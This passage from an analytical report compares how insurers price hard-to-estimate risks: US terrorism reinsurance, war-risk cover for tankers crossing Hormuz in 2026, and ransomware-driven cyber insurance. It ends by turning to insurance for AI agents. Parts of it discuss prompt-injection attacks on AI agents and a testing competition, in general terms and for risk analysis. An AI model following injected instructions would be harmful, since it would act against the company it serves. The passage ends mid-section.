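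An insurer with $1 billion of eligible premiums and $700 million of losses from a certified attack would pay the first $200 million and $100 million of the remaining $500 million. The government would pay the other $400 million. The insurer would still lose $300 million, so it has good reason to keep limiting how much it insures in one place. Insurers and the government together have to pay no more than $100 billion of losses a year.

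Eligible premiums came to $327 billion in 2025, so insurers' deductibles, set at 20% of premiums, total about $65 billion. If an attack as costly as September 11 ($59 billion) hit every insurer in proportion to its premiums, nearly all of the losses would fall within the deductibles and the government would pay little or nothing. Real attacks hit particular places and particular insurers, so the government backstop mainly protects companies whose policies are concentrated in the city attacked.

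The government also gets much of its money back. If insurers' own payments total less than a threshold, $58.7 billion for 2026, the Treasury must collect 140% of what the government spent through surcharges on commercial policies. For example, if the government paid $10 billion of the $30 billion in insured losses from an attack, it would have to collect $14 billion. Customers would pay the surcharge even if they had declined terrorism cover.

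Surcharges postpone part of the pricing problem until after an attack. An ordinary insurer has to estimate how often attacks will happen so that it can collect enough money beforehand. The Treasury can wait for an attack, see what it cost and then bill businesses, because Congress can require them to pay the surcharge. A private insurer that tried this would lose its customers to a competitor that had suffered no loss. Anyone who proposes a similar backstop for AI, as some people now do, would have to decide which companies should pay the surcharge.

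The program expires on December 31, 2027. The House of Representatives passed an extension 373 to 15 on June 29, 2026, according to RER. The Senate passed its own version unanimously on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both bills would extend the program through 2034, but the House bill would also raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million from 2029. After the Senate vote, the two chambers still had to agree on a single text.

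### What customers pay

The Federal Insurance Office estimates that insurers earned about $64.1 billion in premiums for terrorism cover between 2003 and 2025, or between 1% and 2% of all premiums in the eligible kinds of insurance. The estimate excludes captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves. A substantial majority of policies include at least some terrorism cover, sometimes at no extra charge. Take-up has declined somewhat, but the Office could not tell whether this was due to wider changes in the insurance market or to customers' own decisions. Places of worship buy the cover more often than businesses do, and it makes up a larger share of their premiums.

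At these prices, insurers can do little to reward good security. At the average rate, a company that pays $100,000 for commercial insurance would pay $1,000 to $2,000 of that for terrorism cover. Halving that part of the premium would save it $500 to $1,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for a guard. The Chicago bank of the 1920s cut its burglary premium by about three-quarters with an alarm and a watchman. The lack of a discount may do less harm than it seems to, since some of the protection a discount would have encouraged would only have sent the attacker to another building.

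The Treasury uses models mainly to find out who would pay after an attack. It has asked insurers to work out their losses from hypothetical attacks, one in Newark for 2025 and one in Ashburn, Virginia, for 2026. The Ashburn scenario included cyber losses as well as property damage and injuries to workers. Such exercises can show that an insurer has too much exposure in one place, but they don't estimate how likely the attack is. The Treasury has also worked with the National Science Foundation to set up a research centre to improve insurers' modelling of terrorism and catastrophic cyber risks.

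The premium depends on much besides measurement. Experts judge which targets are attractive to attackers, and insurers limit how much they could lose in one place, as they did before 2001. The government's promise lets insurers offer cover without having to charge enough to survive the worst attack on their own.

### Too few attacks to check the price

No certified attack has ever triggered the program, according to Hemenway. Insurers' $64.1 billion over 23 years is about $2.8 billion a year. Ignoring inflation, expenses and investment income, that would cover one attack as costly as September 11 every 21 years.

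Nobody can say whether customers have paid too much or too little. If large attacks arrive at a constant rate, 23 years without one are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with any rate from zero to about one every eight years. Expected losses could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to $7.7 billion a year, nearly three times what customers have paid. Woo's model makes the record even harder to interpret, because a long quiet period could mean that strict security has worked and that the risk will return when security relaxes.

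The details of his model are even harder to check. To estimate how the chance of attack falls from one tier of cities to the next, an analyst would need data from many large attacks on American cities. Foiled plots provide some evidence about which targets terrorists prefer, but security services may discover some kinds of plot more easily than others. No large attack has tested how quickly a Treasury Secretary would certify an act whose motive was unclear, or whether businesses would accept years of surcharges for cover they had declined.

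AI testers can observe how attackers respond to a defence, which terrorism insurers have mostly had to guess. Testers can strengthen one model and see whether attackers switch to another, or give the same attacker more time and information and count how many more attacks succeed. The prompt-injection competition alone produced 272,000 attempts. But these experiments cannot show how many people outside the laboratory will try to cause a catastrophe, or how large the losses would be if one of them succeeded.

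## War risk on ships: cover repriced for each voyage

Marine insurers charge shipowners almost nothing for war cover in peacetime, and agree a new price, usually valid for a week, when a ship is about to enter a dangerous area. This means they don't have to estimate how often wars will break out. In 2026 the war between Iran and the United States and Israel severely tested this method at the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Before the war, a fifth of the world's seaborne oil and liquefied gas passed through the strait.

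### Separate cover for war

For more than 200 years, the standard policy at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, covered capture by enemies as well as storms. *Revisiting the five powers war risk exclusion* (Kilpatrick, 2024) describes how insurers began to exclude capture and hostilities from some marine policies after repeated wars between Britain, France and the United States. Insurers willing to take the risk sold separate cover for it. In 1898 the Lloyd's market resolved to put the exclusion in every marine policy.

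Insurers can price storms and collisions from past claims, as they do accidental fires, but war losses can stay near zero for years and then ruin an insurer within months. Kilpatrick notes that losses in the American Civil War nearly ruined the country's marine insurers.

### An annual policy with a seven-day price

Shipowners buy war cover by the year. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents insurers at Lloyd's, calls the peacetime premium little more than notional. At the same rate, an average family car would cost under £1 a year to insure. If the car is worth £15,000, the rate is less than 0.007% of its value a year. For a $100 million tanker, that is less than $7,000 a year.

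The annual premium can be this low because it doesn't cover trips to dangerous places. The Joint War Committee, a group of senior underwriters (the people who decide which risks to insure and at what price), publishes a list of those places. The committee's *JWC Listed Areas* (2026) added Bahrain, Djibouti, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar on 3 March 2026, three days after the war began. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Joint War Committee* explains that the additions in the Gulf were countries with US bases, which had become likely targets. Underwriters and brokers negotiate the price for each ship, and the committee plays no part in this.

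Under the market's standard clauses, reproduced in The Swedish Club's *List of Areas of Perceived Enhanced Risk* (2026), an owner who wants to send a ship into a listed area must tell the insurer and agree any extra premium. For most areas, an owner who forgets to tell the insurer beforehand can still get cover by reporting the trip promptly and accepting the insurer's terms. For a few, including Iran, Russia and the Black Sea, the owner must get agreement first. Argus Media's *War risk insurance and AWRP* (2026) explains that the extra premium is usually a percentage of the ship's insured value. It typically buys seven days of cover, and insurers review their rates every 24 hours, according to MarineLink's *Oil Tanker Insurance Triples Amidst Global Shipping Tensions* (2026).

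Insurers can add places to the list during the year by giving seven days' notice, or 72 hours' notice if the circumstances involve China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. An owner who doesn't reply counts as having agreed. If a ship is still in a newly listed country when the notice runs out, its war cover there stops unless the owner has agreed new terms. The Swedish Club's *Club Clauses for War Risk Insurance 2026* (2026) also lets either side cancel the whole war cover on seven days' notice, after which the insurer must reinstate it if both sides agree a new rate.

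Several insurers used these rights in the first days of the war, and many people took the notices to mean that ships could no longer get cover. The Lloyd's Market Association denied this. It had surveyed the main underwriters, and 88% of those who replied were still willing to insure hulls against war. Its members had an interest in saying so, but brokers were quoting prices throughout March.

### The price of crossing Hormuz

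The best-known figures come from Marcus Baker of Marsh, a large insurance broker. On 22 July he said that the extra premium had risen from 1–3% of a ship's value "weeks ago" to 7.5–10%, according to S&P Global's *Middle East shipping insurance costs rise on Hormuz risks* (2026). For a $100 million tanker, that is a rise from $1–3 million to $7.5–10 million per crossing.

Even the lower range was a wartime price. Argus Media reports rates of 0.15% to 0.2% in the week before the war, and Lin (2026), in *IMO chief urges governments to curb high insurance rates, prompts insurers' backlash*, gives a pre-war rate of 0.25%. The July price was therefore at least 30 times the pre-war price.

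The premium had peaked before, reaching about 5% by 16 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Shipping Insurance Costs to Cross Hormuz Soar After Ship Attacks* (2026). Mohindru's *War risk insurance cost off highs but still elevated in Persian Gulf* (2026) reports that it had fallen to 1% by 27 March, as more ships crossed and hopes of an agreement grew. It climbed again before a preliminary peace agreement in June. By 9 July, when the ceasefire had nearly collapsed, it was 2% to 6%, according to gCaptain's *Hormuz War-Risk Cover Climbs as Shipowners Pull Back* (2026).

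| Date in 2026 | Quoted premium | Cost for a $100 million tanker | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week before the war | 0.15–0.2% | $150,000–$200,000 | Argus Media |
| 3 March | about 1% | $1 million | Argus Media |
| 16 March | about 5% | $5 million | Bloomberg Law |
| 27 March | about 1% | $1 million | Mohindru |
| Early June | 5–10% | $5–10 million | Lin |
| After the agreement of 17 June | 3–4% | $3–4 million | Lin |
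| 9 July | 2–6% | $2–6 million | gCaptain |
| 22 July | 7.5–10% | $7.5–10 million | S&P Global |
| 24 September | 6–9% | $6–9 million | MarineLink |

These quotes come from different brokers, which explains some of the movement. Mohindru puts the March peak at 2.5%, half of Bloomberg Law's figure. Nobody publishes the rates that owners and insurers finally agree on, and owners often get large discounts if they make no claim. But the swings are far too big to be explained by differences between brokers alone.

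It is harder to judge how the risk has changed since September. Attacks on tankers increased in October and continued at the higher rate in November (Longley, Soon and MacDonald, 2026, *Iran Intensifies Hormuz Tanker Attacks Just as Oil Prices Slide*), but oil exports from the Middle East had also recovered to nearly their pre-war level. An insurer cares about attacks per crossing, which may have risen or fallen.

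### What the underwriters knew

On the day Baker quoted at least 7.5% for Hormuz, he quoted 0.5% for the Bab al-Mandab, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, and 0.1% for Saudi Red Sea ports that ships could reach without passing through that strait. Insuring the same $100 million tanker would have cost at least $7.5 million, $500,000 or $100,000 depending on where it was going, so an insurer could not have set the price by inspecting the ship alone.

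Underwriters relied mostly on news, such as reports that eight ships had been hit around Hormuz between 13 and 20 July. They also reacted to threats. On 20 July the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen aligned with Iran, declared an embargo on Saudi shipping. Within two days the Bab al-Mandab rate rose from 0.3% to 0.5%, although Baker said it was still unclear whether the Houthis would act. The Joint War Committee then moved the edge of its listed area in the Red Sea more than 800 kilometres north.

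By September the price of cover depended more on a tanker's business connections than on its route, because the Houthis had promised to attack only ships linked to Saudi Arabia. MarineLink reports quotes of about 3% for Saudi-linked tankers calling at Yanbu, the main Saudi oil port on the Red Sea, and up to 7% for ports further south. Tankers without a Saudi connection paid 0.2% to 0.3% to sail through the same sea. In the first weeks around Hormuz, by contrast, the Lloyd's Market Association had seen no consistent pattern in the ownership of the ships attacked, so underwriters had less information for setting prices.

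Military protection also mattered. The head of one shipping company said in September that Hormuz was easier than the Red Sea because American aircraft gave ships in the strait some protection. The ship itself made some difference too. In early June, some tanker owners reported paying 7% to 9% for ships carrying refined products and 5% to 5.75% for those carrying crude oil.

### Was 7.5% too much?

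Baker's July quote can be checked very roughly against the hits in the week before it. S&P Global counted 16 crossings on 20 July and 10 the next day. If about 15 ships a day crossed from 13 to 20 July, the eight hits in that period came from about 120 crossings, or one hit for every 15. Even if every hit had destroyed the ship, claims would have averaged 6.7% of the ships' value, slightly less than the lowest quote. Most hits probably did much less damage. Some ships also crossed with their tracking switched off, so the real risk per crossing may have been lower.

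But eight hits are too few to settle the matter, since they are consistent with a risk anywhere from about 3% to 13% per crossing. Underwriters also had to allow for the next week being worse than the last, and this part of the price can rise before anyone has attacked a ship. During the 2025 fighting between Israel and Iran, Gulf premiums rose from 0.125% to about 0.2% although no missile had struck a merchant ship there, according to Insurance Business' *Shipping cover leaps by 60% as tensions rise*. Baker called it an "uncertainty premium".

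On 8 July the head of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, complained that premiums still reflected the peak of the crisis, and asked governments to press insurers to lower them. The insurers' international union replied that premiums reflected the risk and were well below their peak. Two weeks later, premiums were back near that peak. This supports the insurers in this case, since a price based on the calm of late June would have been far too low by the end of July.

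### When the state takes the risk

Repricing fails if the danger grows beyond what private insurers can carry at any price, as it did in both world wars. As the First World War approached, the British government arranged to reinsure much of the war cover on hulls and set up a State Insurance Office for cargo. Congress created a Bureau of War Risk Insurance in September 1914, while the United States was still neutral, because American ships could not find adequate cover. Both governments did the same on a much larger scale in the Second World War. Kilpatrick writes that when a ship disappeared without trace, nobody could say whether a torpedo or a storm had sunk it, and that the American government and the private insurers sometimes split the loss equally.

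By 1949 British and American insurers had announced that their war cover would end automatically if another major war began. That year the chairman of the US Maritime Commission told Congress that enemy action on that scale was "beyond the financial capacity of the insurance companies", and he also mentioned how unpredictable the attacks were and how much value was concentrated in one place. From 1952 the American government issued standby policies that would start when the private ones ended and last up to 30 days while it organised a full scheme. The Swedish Club's 2026 clauses still end cover at once if war breaks out between any two of the five powers.

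The war of 2026 did not trigger the clause, because Iran is not one of the five. But in March President Trump ordered a government agency to insure trade in the Gulf, although analysts could not tell which ships would qualify (Insurance Journal, *Maritime Insurance Premiums Surge as Iran Conflict Widens*, 2026). By late June the insurers Chubb, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway were backing a $40 billion American reinsurance facility (Recamara, *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles*, 2026). Premiums still reached 10% in July. Baker thought insurers had enough capital to cover a typical tanker 25 times over but were increasingly reluctant to use it.

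### Who carries the uncertainty

A short policy limits what a bad estimate can cost the insurer. An insurer that covers ten crossings a week by $100 million tankers, and charges 1% of a ship's value when the expected loss has risen to 5%, loses $40 million a week on average. If it notices and reprices after a week, it can survive the mistake, but a price fixed for a year could cost it about $2 billion. The insurer therefore needs only a tolerable guess about the risk over the next seven days and doesn't have to know the long-run frequency of war.

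The shipowner bears the uncertainty instead. Just before the war, carrying 265,000 tonnes of crude from the Gulf to China earned about $12 million, and war cover for a $100 million ship cost about 2% of those earnings. On 22 July a slightly larger cargo earned about $21 million, and the premium was equal to between 36% and 48% of that income. An owner who had agreed a freight rate in early July and bought cover two weeks later could have lost the whole profit on the voyage. A delay inside the Gulf could add to the owner's costs, because the cover might run out and need renewing at the new price.

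Many owners stopped buying cover at the highest prices. Insurance Day's *Hormuz war risk premiums surpass 10%* (2026) reports that few seemed to take policies at 7.5% to 10%. The Lloyd's Market Association had argued in March that fear for crews kept ships away, not the cost or lack of insurance. Fear was probably the main reason, but cost also mattered. S&P Global's *Hormuz insurance costs deter clean tankers more than crude carriers* (2026) cites brokers who found that premiums deterred product tankers more than crude carriers, because wartime freight rates had risen less for product tankers. The method can still be working when few owners buy, because a high price gives them a good reason to keep ships and crews out of danger.

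### A seven-day policy for an AI agent

An insurer could offer similar terms to a company that runs an AI agent. Suppose a breach would cost the company $10 million and the chance of one is normally 0.5% a year, so the expected loss is about $1,000 a week. Someone then publishes a new prompt injection, and the insurer raises its estimate to 2% a week, which brings the expected loss to $200,000 a week. The company can pay a premium that reflects the new estimate, run the agent uninsured, or stop it from reading outside email until the developer fixes the model, much as a shipowner can stay out of a listed area.

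The notice period would largely determine who pays for new attacks. If the developer needs five days to repair the model and the insurer must give seven days' notice, the insurer bears the whole risk at the old price. With 24 hours' notice, the insured company bears most of it. Seven days is short notice for a ship that needs time to leave the Gulf, but it is very long when anyone can copy an attack in minutes. Cover that the insurer could withdraw at once would be nearly worthless against new attacks, even if it paid well for old ones.

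The insurer would also have to find out about the attack. A burning tanker is easy to notice, but a successful prompt injection may go undetected. Premiums could stay low for weeks after attackers start using a new method, then rise just as the developer fixes the vulnerability.

An AI insurer would have one advantage over a war-risk underwriter, who can't test a ship by attacking it. The AI insurer could try the new attack on each customer's agent the same afternoon and raise the price only for customers whose agents failed. The result would cover only that attack, but it would need to hold only for the week the policy lasts.

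Much would depend on whether the company could do without the agent for a while. A shop that uses an agent to draft advertisements could switch it off for a week, just as an owner can keep a tanker waiting outside the strait. A hospital that had rebuilt its admissions around an agent would be closer to the ships stuck inside the Gulf in March, which were running low on fuel and supplies while their owners decided whether to pay.

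## Cyber insurance and ransomware

Cyber insurance covers losses from attacks on computers and from some computer failures. Most policies run for a year at a fixed price, unlike the war cover for ships at Hormuz, but attackers can change their methods within days. The biggest source of claims is ransomware, software that criminals use to lock a company's files until it pays. Insurers therefore have to price a risk created by people who react to each new defence and sometimes to the policy itself.

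Currat, Perry and Yong (2026), in *Cyber insurance unpacked*, describe two kinds of cover. First-party cover pays for the company's own losses, such as the cost of investigating the attack and restoring data, income lost while systems are down, and often the ransom. Third-party cover pays for claims by other people, such as customers whose data leaked. Lost business makes up 51% of the cost, according to figures they cite from the reinsurer Munich Re, so a company that refuses to pay a ransom can still have a large claim.

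### Prices borrowed from competitors

The first cyber insurers had almost no past claims to work from. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience through Insurance* (Mauro and Grossman, 2025) reports that AIG began selling a policy for internet businesses in 1997 at $2,500 a year, with 25% off for websites that passed a security audit. Some early insurers made up for the missing data by inspecting customers closely. One firm charged users of Microsoft's Windows NT 5% to 15% more because of what it had found in 400 security assessments.

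Competition later made such inspections too expensive, and many insurers replaced them with short questionnaires. In 2015 the head of a small business told a US Senate subcommittee that her company had fully adopted a federal cybersecurity framework, but the insurance renewal form gave her no way to report this. The premium rose 12% because the company's revenue had grown.

Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, studied documents that insurers had filed with American state regulators between 2007 and 2017. One insurer said it had developed its rates by "analyzing the rates of the main competitors". Others used numbers from different kinds of insurance. For the simplest policies, insurers charged every small business the same price. For one kind of cover, an insurer assumed a 0.20% yearly chance of an attack costing $49,800, which gives an expected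 loss of $99.60. It set the premium at $153 so that 35% of it would be left after expected losses.

Other insurers started with a price based on the customer's size and multiplied it by factors for industry and security. One used a factor of 0.80 to 0.90 for a company that had a written security policy and reviewed it every year, and 1.10 to 1.20 for a company that did neither. Having and reviewing a policy could therefore cut the premium by as much as a third, whether or not anyone followed it. Only 35% of the 96 rate schedules in the study considered security at all.

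### The ransomware wave

These prices worked well for a while. In 2015, American cyber insurers paid out 41% of their premiums in claims, a share known as the loss ratio. By 2020 the ratio had reached 66.9%, partly because of ransomware, and individual insurers' ratios ranged from 24.6% to 114%. The average was still slightly below the 70% for American property and casualty insurance as a whole. But that wider ratio had stayed between 67% and 74% for a decade, while the cyber ratio was rising fast, so insurers had good reason to worry.

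Insurers raised prices and reduced cover. GAO (2021) cites a survey of brokers in which more than half of the respondents' clients paid 10% to 30% more in late 2020, and reports that insurers lowered coverage limits for some customers, including those in healthcare and education. According to Currat and colleagues, many insurers also set a separate, lower limit for ransomware losses and began to require particular security controls. Common requirements were multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), software that monitors each computer for signs of attack, and dividing the network so that an intruder can't reach all of it.

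Insurers also began to scan customers' systems from outside. A scan can find an exposed login page, but it can't easily show whether staff would notice an intruder or whether the backups work. The think tank FDD (2026) writes that insurers still base underwriting on companies' own statements about their security. By contrast, an insurer that offered the Chicago bank a discount for its watchman could check that he signalled every hour.

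Prices then fell while claims kept rising. American premiums fell for the first time in 2024, by 7%, although the number of claims rose almost 40%, according to Business Insurance's *Cyber insurance premiums fall in U.S. for first time, up globally*. In 2025 the loss ratio rose from 48.7% to 53%, and in early 2026 prices fell for the eighth quarter in a row, according to Hinton's (2026) *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*. An analyst at the rating agency AM Best, quoted by Reinsurance News, said the earlier ransomware surge had led to "an immediate increase in pricing", while this time the price cuts were accelerating.

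Insurers can still profit at a 53% loss ratio, and AM Best kept a stable outlook for the market in July 2026, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026). The 53% figure is an average, and loss ratios among the biggest American groups ranged from under 4% to 88% in 2025.

The number of claims can be misleading too. Among the insurer Chubb's customers with at least $1 billion in revenue, claims fell from about 15 per 100 policies in 2024 to about 10 in 2025, but the average claim doubled from $2.2 million to $4.4 million. The expected cost per policy therefore rose by about a third, from $330,000 to $440,000. The average claim from small and midsize customers fell from $215,000 to $142,000 over the same period.

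### What the criminals know about their victims

Early ransomware gangs only locked files, so a company with good backups could restore its files without paying. Many gangs now copy the data first and threaten to publish it, which is called double extortion, and some also threaten the victim's customers or employees. Backups are as reliable as before, but a company that has them may still have a reason to pay, because restoring files doesn't stop the gang from publishing the data.

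Tom Meurs, a cybercrime researcher at the University of Twente, and his team modelled two decisions by ransomware victims together, whether to pay and how much. They used 481 attacks reported to the Dutch police or handled by a company that helps victims respond. According to the university, insurance was associated with ransoms up to 2.8 times higher but did not affect how often victims paid. The university also reports, in its summary of his thesis, that victims with usable backups were 27 times less likely to pay.

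Computer Weekly reports instead that insured companies paid 2.7 times more often. This is probably a mistake, since the number is so close to the university's figure for the size of payments. The Record also links insurance to higher ransoms, but not necessarily to the decision to pay.

Insurance could raise ransoms in several ways. Meurs told Computer Weekly that criminals often search a victim's network for its insurance documents and use them to set their demands. Victims may also bargain less hard when an insurer is paying. But the link between insurance and higher ransoms may not be entirely causal, because insured companies may differ from uninsured ones in wealth or in how much they would lose by refusing to pay.

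It is harder to tell whether gangs prefer insured companies. The Dutch data covers only victims, so it can't show whether insured companies were attacked more often than uninsured ones. A simple comparison of attack rates would also mislead, because large companies are more attractive to gangs and more likely to buy insurance. Meurs estimated a 1.3% yearly risk for Dutch companies with more than 250 employees, and Mauro and Grossman cite an estimate that 80% of large companies have cyber insurance, compared with 10% of small and midsize ones. Suppose there are 1,000 large companies with that risk and 10,000 smaller ones with a yearly risk of 0.3%. Gangs that ignored insurance would still attack 0.74% of the insured companies and 0.32% of the uninsured ones each year.

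Gangs that find a victim's insurance policy only after breaking in can use it to set the ransom but not to choose the victim. If they could identify insured victims beforehand, they would have a reason to target them, since the Dutch figures imply that the same number of attacks would bring in up to 2.8 times the income.

A separate limit on ransom payments weakens that incentive. Suppose a company would need $2 million to recover without paying, and its policy covers either cost in full. Any ransom below $2 million then saves the insurer money. If the policy instead covers recovery in full but only $250,000 of a ransom, the company has to pay anything above that itself, so it has little reason to agree to a larger ransom. Its insurer may then pay $2 million for recovery, while all insurers benefit from crime being less profitable.

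Other evidence on payments is mixed. The insurer Coalition found that a record 86% of affected businesses refused to pay in 2025, but Currat and colleagues, who cite this figure, also write that payment rates are increasing. The samples differ a great deal. Coalition's data cover its own customers, most surveys rely on what companies choose to admit, and firms that negotiate with gangs handle mostly severe cases.

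One such firm, GuidePoint Security, handled 29 negotiations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026). About six clients (21%) paid, compared with nine of 18 a year earlier. The average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000, but the average over all negotiations, including those where the client paid nothing, fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. Perhaps only the worst-hit companies still pay, which would raise the average payment even if the gangs had not changed their demands. With only about six payments, a single large one could also explain the increase.

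### When every customer has the same lock

Insurers want to know which controls prevent losses, but claims data can easily mislead them. The newsletter Lion Specialty reports that 87% of ransomware claims in 2025 began with an attack through the systems that let staff log in remotely. It also reports that one gang accounted for 40% of all ransomware claims, and that 60% of that gang's victims had leading software for protecting individual computers.

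To judge the software from the 60% of victims who used it, we also need to know what share of all customers used it. If that share was also 60%, users were as likely as other customers to become victims. If it was 90%, users were about 83% less likely than the rest to become victims. Even then, the software might not account for the whole difference, because companies that buy it may be more careful in other ways.

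The figure for remote access is more useful for deciding what to fix first. It fits the view of Lauren Winchester of the insurer Travelers, who says most ransomware gangs haven't needed AI to find new ways in. In Hinton's *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI To Get In* (2026), she points to vulnerable remote-access systems and to criminals who sell stolen access cheaply. Gangs might still move to another route if every company secured remote access.

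Gangs might also move to weaker targets, as terrorists can. This matters more to insurers as more companies adopt a control. Suppose there are 10,000 companies, all insured, and gangs succeed 100 times a year when no company has the control. A company with the control is a quarter as likely to be a victim as one without it. The table compares gangs that always find another victim, and so still succeed 100 times a year, with gangs that give up when the control stops them.

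| Companies with the control | Claims per 1,000 protected, gangs switch | Claims per 1,000 unprotected, gangs switch | Total claims if gangs give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 10.8 | 93 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 16.0 | 63 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 30.8 | 33 |
| 100% | 10.0 | none left | 25 |

If gangs switch, the total stays at 100 in every row, but protected companies still have a quarter as many claims as unprotected ones until every company is protected. An insurer that compared the two groups would always find that the control prevents 75% of claims. If it offered discounts based on the first row and every customer then adopted the control, its claims per protected customer would nearly quadruple.

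To find out whether gangs switch targets, an insurer has to look at total attacks as the control spreads. The evidence so far is inconclusive. Claims per policy fell among Chubb's largest customers, which suggests that their security improved, while GuidePoint counted a record 2,760 ransomware victims in the third quarter of 2026. We would expect both figures if gangs had moved to easier targets. But Chubb's figure includes other kinds of cyber claim, and the record number of victims may be due to more attackers, since the number of gangs has also reached a record.

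### One attack on many policyholders

Burglars and most ransomware gangs break into one company at a time, but some malicious software spreads by itself. NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data, spread around the world in June 2017. Western governments later blamed the Russian military. According to Currat and colleagues, about 85% of the insured losses fell on property policies that neither included nor excluded cyberattacks. Insurers call this kind of exposure "silent cyber".

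Some property insurers had to pay for a risk they had never priced. Insurers of the drug company Merck argued that a war exclusion in its property policies applied to a cyberattack, but a New Jersey appeals court rejected this in 2023. Lloyd's had already told its insurers in 2019 to state in every policy whether the policy covered cyber risks. It later issued guidance on excluding losses from war and from some state-backed attacks outside war, because such attacks can spread widely and do great damage.

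These exclusions make payment depend on who attacked, as in arson and terrorism insurance. Attackers rarely identify themselves, so two companies with identical damage may have to wait for a government or a court to decide whether a state was responsible. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors noted in 2025 that courts may not yet have tested the wording. Some cyber insurers now sell cover for the excluded risk separately, as marine insurers did with war.

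The reason for the exclusions is correlated loss, in which one event causes claims from many customers. Suppose an insurer has n customers, each with a chance p of a claim this year, and the correlation between any two customers' claims is ρ. The variance of the total number of claims is

n·p·(1-p)·[1+(n-1)·ρ].

If the insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of making a claim, it expects 100 claims. If claims are independent (ρ = 0), as in the arson example, the standard deviation is about 10. If the correlation between any two customers' claims is only 0.01, the standard deviation is about 100, as large as the expected number of claims.

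Insuring more customers doesn't make total claims much more predictable if the claims are even slightly correlated. With 100,000 customers, the standard deviation falls to about 3% of expected claims if claims are independent, but stays near 100% if their correlation is 0.01. As with terrorism, insurers can learn little about the risk from a few quiet years, so they rely on invented scenarios, such as a failure at a large cloud provider. Three companies provide over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, so customers in different industries and countries may depend on the same one. Most of the models for such catastrophes come from three vendors, and the models can give different results for the same set of policies.

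The speed of attackers also affects the correlation. Hinton cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that the average time to exploit a software flaw fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours. When attackers took years, most customers had time to install a fix first, and those who were slow to do so were attacked separately. If attackers need 10 hours, nearly every customer with the flaw may still be vulnerable at the same time.

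Clearer policy wording has reduced silent cyber but not eliminated it. In a 2022 test by British regulators, it accounted for about 7% of insurers' losses in each of three hypothetical disasters. In September 2026 the rating agency Moody's warned that silent cyber was gradually returning to property and casualty insurance, according to *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026).

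### More attacks on the same systems

On 3 November 2026, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws, although AI was helping people find many more. Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen since September.

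Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap AI models that anyone can download, or with access bought from illicit resellers. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the Centre said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

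Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. Some of the increase may come from single attacks that led several companies to file reports, but most companies' defences can hardly have become eight times worse in half a year. An insurer could therefore have assessed the companies' systems accurately in the spring and still badly underestimated the number of claims in October.

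If the NCSC is right about good practice, the extra attacks have mostly harmed companies with poor security. Raising every premium by the same percentage would then overcharge careful companies and undercharge careless ones. The old discount for having a written security policy would be much too small if companies with a policy really were more secure, and as useless as before if they merely had the document. San Jose (2026) warns in *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask* that a change in how ransomware gets in has put at risk the cover customers think they have.

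The broker Marsh found a sharp increase in the cyber incidents its clients reported (Insurance Journal, *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows*, 2026). GuidePoint had already said in October that risk models based on attackers' effort needed revisiting. A company that is as hard to breach as before is at greater risk if AI makes attacks cheaper.

The cost of each claim may rise as well. Many policies promise help from specialists who investigate an attack and restore systems, but the number of specialists is limited. Satter (2026), in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, reports that the security company Sygnia reached its limit when a client in Asia reported a breach on 29 October. A company that waits a week for help may lose another week's income, and its insurer may have to pay for that loss too. Claims from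 separate attacks then become correlated, because the victims compete for the same specialists.

At a loss ratio of 53%, claims could rise by nearly 90% before they exceeded premiums, or by less if we count the insurers' expenses. Insurers may not know for months whether they have passed that point, since companies can take that long to discover and report a breach. They also can't correct most prices until policies renew. If renewals are spread evenly over the year, an insurer that doubles its prices in December will still have half of its customers on the old price in June.

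## Insurance and certification for AI systems

When an attacker tricks a company's AI agent into paying the wrong person, the company will probably have to claim under a policy written for other risks. According to Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the industry report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may lie in policies that neither include nor exclude it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led the report, certifies and insures AI agents, so it gains if companies doubt their existing cover. Insurers have responded much as they did to silent cyber, by excluding AI from some ordinary policies and selling separate cover for it.

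### Exclusions for accident and attack alike

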